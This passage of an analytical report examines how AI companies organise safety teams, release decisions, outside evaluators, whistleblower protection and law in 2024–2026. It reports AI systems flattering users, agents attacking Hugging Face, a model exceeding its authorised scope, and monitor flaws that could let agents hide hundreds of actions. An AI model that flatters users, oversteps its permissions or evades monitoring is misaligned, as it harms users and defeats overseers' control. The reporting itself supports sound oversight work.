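AGI Readiness was a smaller team that advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were ready for very powerful AI. Its head, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI moved the staff to other teams. Fortune (2024) reported that part of the team's work went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and that Brundage didn't say where the other staff would go. OpenAI said it supported Brundage's plan to do policy research outside the industry. He wanted more freedom to publish. Fortune noted an earlier conflict over publishing at OpenAI, when Altman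 reproached a board member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company.

Brundage also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready, and that OpenAI's leaders wouldn't find this controversial. He added that whether OpenAI would be ready in time was a different question. If he was right about the leaders, his team had no trouble persuading them that the company wasn't ready, but the team was closed anyway.

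OpenAI announced a team called Mission Alignment on 25 September 2024, about a month before Brundage left. Accounts of its job differ. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says the team promoted OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. The company's own description, cited in Ropek (2026), *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, is closer to technical alignment, with the aim that AI systems should be safe, trustworthy and in line with human values. In early 2026, in what it called a routine reorganisation, OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its head, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". He resigned that July.

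Mission Alignment had seven people and a broad brief, so it could hardly have continued Superalignment, a research programme planned for four years with a claim to a fifth of the company's computing power. Superalignment had already ended as a separate effort in 2024, ten months after it began. Mission Alignment's closure therefore does not look like a second retreat from the same work, although Gizmodo describes the team as apparently Superalignment's successor.

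### Safety moves into research

The July 2026 merger went further than these closures because it changed the reporting line of all of OpenAI's safety teams. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving. His work had covered tests for dangerous capabilities, alignment, and the rules that reward a model for safe behaviour in training, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis and reported to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. By Stan's count, the merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader.

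According to WIRED, Mark Chen wrote in his memo that the faster pace of work had given OpenAI "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Shorter release cycles do make safety reviews harder to fit in. A three-week review takes up a quarter of a twelve-week cycle but half of a six-week one. If the company won't lengthen the cycle, reviewers have to start earlier or do less. Chen hopes the merger will allow an earlier start, but critics fear that reviewers will end up doing less.

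*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter article, makes the critics' main point about structure. The safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to Chen, so the executive in charge of research is also above everyone who checks it. The article considers this more important than how many safety leaders have left. That is a fair description of the reporting line, but Glaese was already OpenAI's head of alignment, so the company gave the joint job to someone from the safety side. Her background should make her quicker to see a safety problem, though it doesn't remove the pressure on her to keep research moving.

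Gizmodo offers a more generous reading, that the industry is young and the points where a company needs safety checks keep changing, so a test that is sensible now could later become an unnecessary bottleneck. It also considers whether OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products faster, but says there is no direct evidence of this in Heidecke's departure.

In the same week, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, which the company said showed worrying forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. Supporters of the merger can argue that only changes in training will fix such behaviour, so safety staff need to work where training happens. Critics can reply that the people who trained the model shouldn't also decide how worrying its behaviour is. Both could be right, because finding the cause of the behaviour and judging how serious it is are different jobs.

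### Whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, its team for assessing catastrophic risks, at the end of July. The company still had a head of preparedness in July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Dylan Scandinaro had held the post since February, when Altman called him "by far the best candidate", as The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reported.

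OpenAI first appeared to defend a change, describing a "streamlining process" before its planned stock market listing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reported that OpenAI president Greg Brockman said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". A spokesperson then said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), the spokesperson said OpenAI's research leaders for the main catastrophic risks all reported to Jain.

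Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, according to The Next Web, which put OpenAI's denial at the top of its story and left the rest unchanged. The Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its report. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports that Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI and moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

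The dispute is partly about what counts as a team. OpenAI still has a Preparedness team if that means people who do related work and answer to the same executive. If a team must have a head whose only job is to run it, the public facts fit the Financial Times' account better, because OpenAI's statement names no separate head of Preparedness and Jain also runs the rest of safety systems.

In its original story, The Next Web complained that no single team now saw the whole picture. OpenAI could answer that Jain does. In the earlier example, one team finds a hacking skill and another finds a gap in the monitoring, and someone has to connect the two. Jain will do so if both reports reach her and she has time to read them closely. A dedicated team has more people to read them, though it could also miss the connection.

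Adnkronos thinks the disappearance of OpenAI's safety teams is unlikely to be a coincidence. It calls Preparedness the third to disappear in two years, although its own list would make it the fourth. The changes may well share a cause, since OpenAI was preparing its stock market listing and Altman had told staff to drop "side quests". But a wish to simplify the company would explain them just as well as a loss of interest in safety.

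OpenAI closed a capability team in the same way that autumn. Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* reported that the company dismantled its robotics team and moved the research under Chen and the hardware work under Brockman. The company's reason was that its general models could handle robotics without a separate structure. This makes it less likely that OpenAI was singling out safety. It doesn't show that merging a safety team is as harmless as merging a robotics team, because a robotics team doesn't exist to check on the rest of the company, and a better general model may be better at robotics without being any safer.

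### After the reorganisation

OpenAI kept assessing catastrophic risks after July, whatever happened to the team. In September it rated Astra "Critical" for cyber capabilities, making it the company's first model to receive that rating. OpenAI said that Astra, with suitable tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company also said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). OpenAI later shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

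This is strong evidence that the tests continued, but weaker evidence that the merger improved them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company would have paid close attention to a model's hacking skills under almost any team structure. The merger might matter more for a danger that hasn't yet embarrassed the company.

In October Aleksander Mądry, the first head of Preparedness, came back to OpenAI. He had left in May to work on making AI more useful to people, but now thought AI had entered a phase in which safety had to be a central priority. He returned at the request of chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, to work with him on the pace of progress and what it should mean for OpenAI's strategy, rather than to lead his old team. This gives an experienced safety specialist direct contact with one of the most senior people in research, as supporters of merging want, but it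 also makes his influence depend heavily on one relationship.

The three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed that month addressed their protest letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that these bodies oversee safety at the company. The protest letter shows that people can also raise concerns outside the line from Jain to Chen.

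Despite their title, the embedded assessors who arrived at OpenAI from four outside organisations in November don't report to its managers. OpenAI's published protocols for them cover disputes, conflicts of interest and the publication of findings. The assessors could combine some of an embedded specialist's knowledge with more independence than a separate internal team has. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts these limits with Altman's promise in September of "employee-like access".

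OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Von Arx's criticism matters most for learning about problems early, because an engineer who suspects that her team's scoring program is faulty will probably message a colleague about it long before she writes a report. No public report up to December 2026 suggests that OpenAI has reversed the merger.

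### Ethics teams at Google, Microsoft and Meta

Companies had reorganised their ethics teams in similar ways several years earlier. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which was part of its research division. In late 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. She set conditions for staying, and Google said it had accepted her resignation, but she says it fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper had left out relevant research, while many researchers inside and outside Google saw the managers' demand as censorship.

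In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell too, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her messages for evidence of how it had treated Gebru. The same week, Google put the team and several related groups under Marian Croak, a vice-president, to bring its work on responsible AI together. The team survived, but it had lost both its leaders within three months, and the remaining staff had seen research executives block a paper about a technology Google wanted to use.

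Microsoft had an Ethics and Society team that helped product designers apply the company's responsible AI principles. A separate body, the Office of Responsible AI, wrote the rules. Former members of the team told Platformer in 2023 that product staff often didn't know how to apply those rules, and that the team's job was to show them. The team had about 30 people in 2020. In October 2022 Microsoft reassigned most of them, leaving about seven, and in March 2023 it laid off the rest during much larger job cuts.

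A Microsoft executive defended the 2022 change by saying it put more of the effort into the product teams, which is the argument for embedding. He also told staff that senior leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Microsoft said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and in the central office. If so, total effort may have grown, but Microsoft would still have lost the people who translated between the central office and the designers. A headcount wouldn't show whether anyone had taken over that job.

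Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most of the staff joined the group that built generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company. Critics saw the move as the end of a team that layoffs had already weakened. It could have let the specialists change the products directly, or it could have turned them into ordinary product engineers within a year. Meta could find out which happened by asking them how they spent that year, but it has not published any such findings.

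OpenAI's ethics team was even smaller. Chloé Bakalar, who left in August 2026 after less than a year as head of ethics, was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*. A source told Axios that people saw that summer's executive departures as an overdue removal of weak leaders, but wasn't referring specifically to her. When a company has only one ethicist, that person's departure leaves nobody in the role, whatever the reason for it.

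### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in 2026

Anthropic has an alignment team under Leike, but it also wants safety to belong to all of its key teams. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reported that Andrea Vallone had joined the alignment team from OpenAI, where she led research on how models should respond to users who show emotional dependency or signs of mental illness. Her appointment puts a specialist in harm to users on a team best known for studying the risks of the models themselves. Anthropic's 2026 transfers will test whether engineers from capability work keep working on safety when the next model runs late.

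Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team is inside its research organisation, so its safety researchers are close to the people who train the models. An internal Responsibility and Safety Council, which has a wider membership, gives a second opinion by reviewing research and products. The company hasn't disclosed how often the council has changed a decision.

Meta has said little about which teams its safety staff now belong to, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the 2023 transfers still shape its work. xAI is even harder to classify. Glass.ai reportedly found two or three full-time safety staff there, too few for a separate team of any size. Either other engineers do safety work as part of their jobs or not much of it gets done, and public profiles don't show which.

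### Closed teams and surviving teams

The companies' reasons for changing their teams are strikingly similar.

| Team | Head or reporting line | Dates | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Superalignment | Chief scientist Sutskever and Leike | July 2023 to May 2024 | Integrate the work into research |
| OpenAI AGI Readiness | Brundage | Until October 2024 | Supported Brundage's plan to do policy research elsewhere |
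| OpenAI Mission Alignment | Achiam | September 2024 to early 2026 | Routine reorganisation |
| OpenAI Safety Systems | Jain, then Glaese, then Chen | Under research since July 2026 | Give safety an earlier role in decisions |
| OpenAI Preparedness | Subject leaders report to Jain | Started 2023, status disputed since July 2026 | Integrate safety and model development |
| Google Ethical AI | Google Research, under Croak from February 2021 | Survived | Bring responsible AI work together |
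| Microsoft Ethics and Society | Worked with product designers | Closed March 2023 | Put more of the effort into product teams |
| Meta Responsible AI | Central team | Split up November 2023 | Put staff closer to product development |

Integration is a respectable reason to reorganize a safety team, but companies can give it whether they want more safety work or less. The histories don't show which arrangement is best, because every change coincided with something else, such as layoffs, a dispute or a race to release a product, and no company kept a similar team under the old arrangement for comparison.

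Frequent reorganisation causes problems of its own. Moharana and colleagues remark that companies swing between central and distributed responsibility, and each time employees have to find out again whom to ask for help. OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months of a planned four years, and its Mission Alignment team lasted about a year and a half. If a team needs a year to earn product managers' trust, it may have little time to use that trust before the company disbands it.

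To learn whether merging works, a company could record how long before a training run the safety staff first see the plan, how often their objections change it, and how much computing power they receive compared with what they request. Superalignment is the only team in the table for which outsiders have had anything like the computing comparison, which they got because news of the broken promise became public.

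## Who can delay or stop a release

When OpenAI didn't give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised, the team's leaders could only complain or leave. Safety experts are often in a similar position just before a release, when a warning changes nothing unless they can hold the model back themselves or persuade somebody who can.

A company might give a safety expert the right to comment on a launch, the right to a written answer, the right to hold the launch until a senior executive overrules her, or a veto. Judging by their published policies, the large AI companies mostly let safety staff advise and leave the decision to top management.

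### The people who decide

At OpenAI, the main adviser on catastrophic risks is the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff from different parts of the company. OpenAI planned the group in 2023 in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on such risks. Under the 2025 version, the group advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The chief executive or someone he appoints then decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

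OpenAI has a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties in California and the European Union. In it, the company promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. It also promises to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could make that judgement out of date, which the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had asked for. But OpenAI decides what counts as acceptable, so the people who apply the promise determine how strict it is.

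OpenAI's board also has a Safety and Security Committee, which became an independent board committee in 2024 and can delay a release until the model meets certain safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. When Delaware's attorney general agreed in October 2025 not to oppose OpenAI's new corporate structure, one of her conditions was that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own rules would permit it. The committee has real authority, but its members are directors, not full-time staff, and they can only stop a release if somebody tells them of a reason to in time.

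Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy gave the release decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. If both had to agree, either could refuse. The officer also handled staff reports that the company had broken the policy, including anonymous ones. But from October 2024 the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, so he too had a large stake in the company and its research.

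Anthropic's board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company. Anthropic designed the trust to appoint a majority of the board, but the trustees don't vote on releases. If they objected to a release, they could choose new directors, who could then replace the chief executive. Millions of people might already be using the model by then.

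Google DeepMind is vaguer about who decides, so a researcher who wanted to stop a release would have to find out which governance body to convince. Its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework allows the general release of a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability only after the "appropriate" governance body has judged the safety case adequate. An earlier version gave several examples of such bodies, including DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and a Google-wide compliance council.

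### The three lines model

Banks and other heavily regulated companies often organise this kind of work using the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model. The first line is the people who run an activity and are responsible for its risks. The second is specialists who set standards, monitor the first line and challenge its decisions. The third is internal auditors. They check whether everyone else follows the company's rules and report to the board, but don't approve anything themselves.

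Suppose a post-training team, working in the first line, finishes a new model, tests it and proposes a release date. A risk specialist in the second line asks why nobody tested the model in long conversations, and says she can't support the release until somebody has. Six months later an auditor picks ten past releases and finds that three went out before the risk specialists had replied. The post-training team has little reason to count such releases, and the specialists may be too busy with the next model to do it.

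This model allows companies to put safety staff under a research executive, as OpenAI did in July 2026. The institute's 2020 version lets companies blend the first two lines and requires only the auditors to be independent of management. By that standard, a company with a merged safety team and strong internal auditors could do better than one with a separate safety team and no auditors.

### Scores for twelve companies

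Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, checked how much of this companies put in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, mostly based on practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian company, scored lowest, at 8%.

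A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median of 18%.

| Part of the framework | Median company | Copying the best on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who advises and challenges them, as well as audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance is easier because other industries already know how to do it. Any company can appoint an auditor, for example, even though nobody knows how to measure the probability that a model will escape human control.

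One criterion is a dedicated executive risk officer, a senior person who can challenge decisions about risk. Anthropic scored 75% on it. Cohere, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role, and the other eight companies scored zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

These scores rate companies' documents, so they could miss a powerful risk officer whom the documents never mention, or give credit for one whom the company ignores. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. Anthropic's 75% illustrates the problem, because it was for a role that Kaplan had combined with leading the company's science.

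The vagueness found in the frameworks is more worrying, because it makes them harder to use in an argument. Most companies write that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate", and leave it unclear who has the final say or a veto. An expert could point to a failed test if the policy required a pause after it, but if management only has to consider a pause, it can do so briefly and continue development.

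Several companies also judge their risk relative to competitors. OpenAI, for example, wrote in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The reason is sensible, since holding back a model does less good when people can get an equally dangerous one elsewhere. But if every company has such a clause, one careless release can loosen the rules for all of them.

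Most of the frameworks scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has listed yet. In 2023 OpenAI planned a dedicated effort to find such "unknown unknowns". Without such an effort, an expert with a new kind of worry may have trouble getting any decision, because the company's process is set up for biology, cyberattacks and a few other subjects.

### A flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, reinforced their anger and doubts, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days, then published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an unusually frank account of how it had approved the release.

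The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the new reward weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. The finished model did well on the company's usual tests, and a small group of users tried it and liked it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The release checks didn't include a test for flattery, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, so management had to weigh a few people's unease against good numbers. It released the model, which OpenAI now says was the wrong call.

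The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem. People tend to like flattery, so a test of whether they like the new model will tend to favour a flattering one. Somebody who understood this could have told management to give the result less weight. The company had the necessary expertise but hadn't made it part of the release process. Flattery also wasn't one of the catastrophic risks that the Safety Advisory Group was there to review.

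OpenAI's account is weak evidence for giving testers a veto, because it covers only the occasion when they were right. They may often have had doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. Suppose a company makes 20 updates a year, its testers feel uneasy about five, and one of those five is really bad. Vetoing all five would stop the bad update but also block four good ones. If the testers could instead hold each update for a week while somebody built a proper test, the total delay would be five weeks, and the good updates would still go out. The bad one would be caught only if the test worked, but a week is short enough for management to grant the delay based on the testers' unease alone.

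OpenAI drew a similar lesson and said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trials looked good. That makes it easier for testers to be heard, but someone still has to decide how much concern is enough to block a launch.

### The successor to Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). An agent with this fault might finish its task and then change files that nobody had asked it to touch.

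Safety had been part of research at OpenAI for about two months by then, so an organisation that merges the two can evidently cancel a launch. That counts against the strongest version of the critics' argument, that a research executive will always choose speed.

I wouldn't take it as proof that the merger gave safety staff more authority, because much else had changed since 2025. The Hugging Face attack had already put the company on alert, and this time the warning came from test results rather than a feeling. OpenAI also still had Astra to sell, and the harm would have fallen on outsiders who could complain or sue, whereas the flattered users had mostly clicked thumbs-up.

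It would help to know whether anyone at OpenAI still wanted to launch the model after seeing the results. If research executives did and safety staff stopped them, that would be good evidence that safety staff have the authority to block a release. If everyone agreed as soon as they saw the results, the case shows that alarming results can persuade executives who are already worried, but not that safety staff could have overruled them.

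### Three dismissals

An expert who can't stop a release has to tell somebody who can, so it matters what she can safely say and to whom. OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. A week later, the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees.

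In the letter they deny mishandling sensitive information outside established procedures. Financial Express quotes their explanation that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was making up its internal rules as it went along. Korbak believed he was following those rules when he talked to METR. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable, which involved a lot of outside contact. They add that he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

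The letter mainly asks OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, continue supporting open discussion between its researchers and outside safety experts, and keep its promise to bring in outside auditors. It also asks for clear rules on working with outside organisations, so that employees don't have to guess what is allowed.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described. The Indian Express (2026) printed the full statement, in which OpenAI's research leaders said that they never dismiss anyone for raising concerns, that they had supported the researchers' work, and that they agree models need to stay monitorable. They gave no details of the violations, saying that they generally keep employment matters private.

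A Wall Street Journal investigation later that month, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gave more details. On 1 September the news site The Information had reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI looked for the source and suspected the three of passing secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically.

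Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and the three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she says she had asked the company to remove it almost a year earlier. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself.

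None of this shows that any of the three people leaked secrets, or that OpenAI fired them for their opinions. The deleted messages might have cleared or incriminated them. The three say they were given different reasons, which could mean that they broke different rules or that the company was looking for reasons to fire them. OpenAI could clear up a lot by naming the rule each of them broke, probably without revealing a secret.

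OpenAI has had a similar dispute before. In April 2024 it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, and he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. thezvi argues that, given this history, a statement in favour of open discussion isn't enough, because OpenAI would make it whether or not it meant it, so staff will watch how OpenAI treats the next person who objects.

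The three said their former colleagues were afraid to speak up. That wouldn't be surprising, because unclear rules make silence the safest choice. AIWI, a group that advises people inside AI companies on raising concerns, cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't show that telling a manager is riskier than telling a regulator, because if 95% of whistleblowers go to their manager first, they will make up most of the retaliation cases even if both routes are equally risky.

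### Outsiders inside the company

Outside evaluators should find it easier to object because the company they judge doesn't employ them. In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let such evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators who know how tests of advanced models can go wrong and who own no shares in the company.

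In a trial at OpenAI that summer, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher for three weeks, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that they found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators haven't checked the fixes. The company received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary with redactions, and the evaluators weren't free to disclose what had been redacted.

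METR and Redwood, both outsiders, found all this in three weeks in a system that OpenAI's own staff had built and knew much better. Their success must be due partly to their skill and partly to the fact that finding flaws was their whole job, but the trial can't separate the two effects.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was more rushed. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outside researchers had six days on site, and there was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

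Anthropic has gone furthest in keeping the September promise. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

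METR's staff can't see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the design of Anthropic's models. Withholding the design protects a valuable secret, but it also makes it hard for evaluators to warn against risky designs. Balesni and Korbak were worried that new designs would let models think without writing their reasoning down. Evaluators who can't see the design can still test whether a finished model's reasoning is readable.

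OpenAI's assessors have narrower jobs. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI admits that this is less than METR proposed. Transluce has six weeks to evaluate OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi calls this welcome but well short of what was promised, and notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

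The dismissed researchers had asked for rules about talking to outsiders. Those rules now exist, but they are strict. Boise State Public Radio reported that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee. An engineer who thinks her manager is hiding a problem will probably not contact Apollo under those terms.

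The companies have some reason to be cautious about sharing secrets with outside evaluators. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own. In one, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models. METR believes they got no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets would be an attractive target, and AI companies also fear that its staff could take those secrets to a rival.

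The announced terms let these evaluators inspect and report, but don't give any of them the power to stop a release. They can influence a release if they finish in time and the company listens, or if the company fears what they will publish. A critical report published two months after a launch can affect only the next one. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027, in which Transluce will learn how test results affect release decisions.

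### What the law requires

Some of these arrangements are no longer entirely voluntary. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models, which can show compliance by signing its Code of Practice. Under the code, finished in 2025, companies should assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work on it, and providing assurance that the work is adequate. This structure is close to the three lines model with a board overseeing it.

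The code also describes an arrangement that regulators will presume to be good enough. Under it, the head of research or product can own the risk, but the executive who supports and monitors the work, such as a chief risk officer, must not also run research or product development. A company could make one vice-president responsible for both research and safety, as OpenAI has, and still fit this description if another executive did the monitoring. It can also meet the requirement another way if it convinces the regulator.

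California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues note that a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 averaged about $120 million a day, or $1 million roughly every 12 minutes. Being caught may hurt a company's reputation more than its finances. The fines also give companies a perverse incentive to promise little, so that they have less to violate.

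The California act also protects whistleblowers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or somebody inside the company with the power to deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such dangers internally and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the company's response.

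Protection under the act therefore depends partly on a person's job. The act clearly covers a safety evaluator who finds that a model can help build a weapon, but it may not cover a capability engineer who happens to find the same thing. California's older whistleblower laws could still protect the engineer if she reports a breach of the law. Spreading safety work across all of a company's teams could make it harder to tell who qualifies. The act also doesn't list private evaluators such as METR among those an employee can report to.

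In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations.

Illinois will legally require audits from 2028. Companies currently choose their outside evaluators and negotiate what those evaluators may see. The requirement will at least remove the option of having no audit, but its further effect will depend on who picks the auditor and whether a bad report obliges the company to act before its next release.

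## Evidence on how assigning responsibility affects safety

Laws and board committees can make somebody responsible for spotting a dangerous release, but that helps only if being responsible changes how people act. Many companies have already given people such jobs, and researchers have interviewed many of them. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of how companies do responsible AI work, published between 2019 and August 2025. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases for more, and followed citations until they found nothing new.

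### New jobs and old complaints

Until about 2022, volunteers did most responsible AI work. Developers told researchers that they had found a bias by chance, or had started checking for one after a casual chat at work. Studies since 2023 more often describe engineers, designers, ethicists and policy analysts with responsible AI in their job titles. At some companies, documenting a model's risks well now counts towards an employee's performance targets.

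Most comparisons between the two periods involve different people at different companies, but one researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. The practitioners thought their field had come to treat ethics as more important.

Two complaints remain after the change. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners often lack the expertise to do responsible AI work well, even when it is their job. Some ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding how the measures differed, then used the results to justify the model. Others tried to prevent sex discrimination by deleting data on people's sex, which does little good if the model can infer sex from work history. Specialists in law and ethics had trouble turning principles into instructions engineers could follow.

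The other complaint, which also appears in more than 120 papers, is that employers give this work lower priority than building and launching products. Responsible AI teams are short of staff and have to fit their tests into a product team's timetable. Managers resist tests that would delay a launch. Practitioners describe burnout and fear that their reviews are becoming a formality.

The studies can't show that creating the jobs achieved little. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, while 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops and only two ran controlled experiments. They are much better evidence of what practitioners say about their work than of what makes a product safer. Employees in many departments would probably tell an interviewer that they need more people and more time. The 120 papers are also not fully independent of one another, since about 80% of the studies included participants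 from the United States and many must have recruited from the same few companies.

Deng and colleagues recommend that companies make somebody explicitly responsible for the results, with staff and a way to escalate concerns. They point out that researchers have barely studied this work at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and that most of the papers concern older kinds of machine learning. Testing whether naming a responsible person changes the product would require building the same product many times, with and without such a person. Companies can't easily do that with human employees, but researchers have done it with AI agents.

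### When a team behaves worse than one agent

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model, on 12 tasks in which doing well for the business conflicted with behaving ethically. In ten of the tasks, the agents acted as consultants for a client, such as a regional bank that wanted higher profits. These ten were based on real cases in which US federal agencies had accused companies of breaking the law. In the other two, the agents wrote software.

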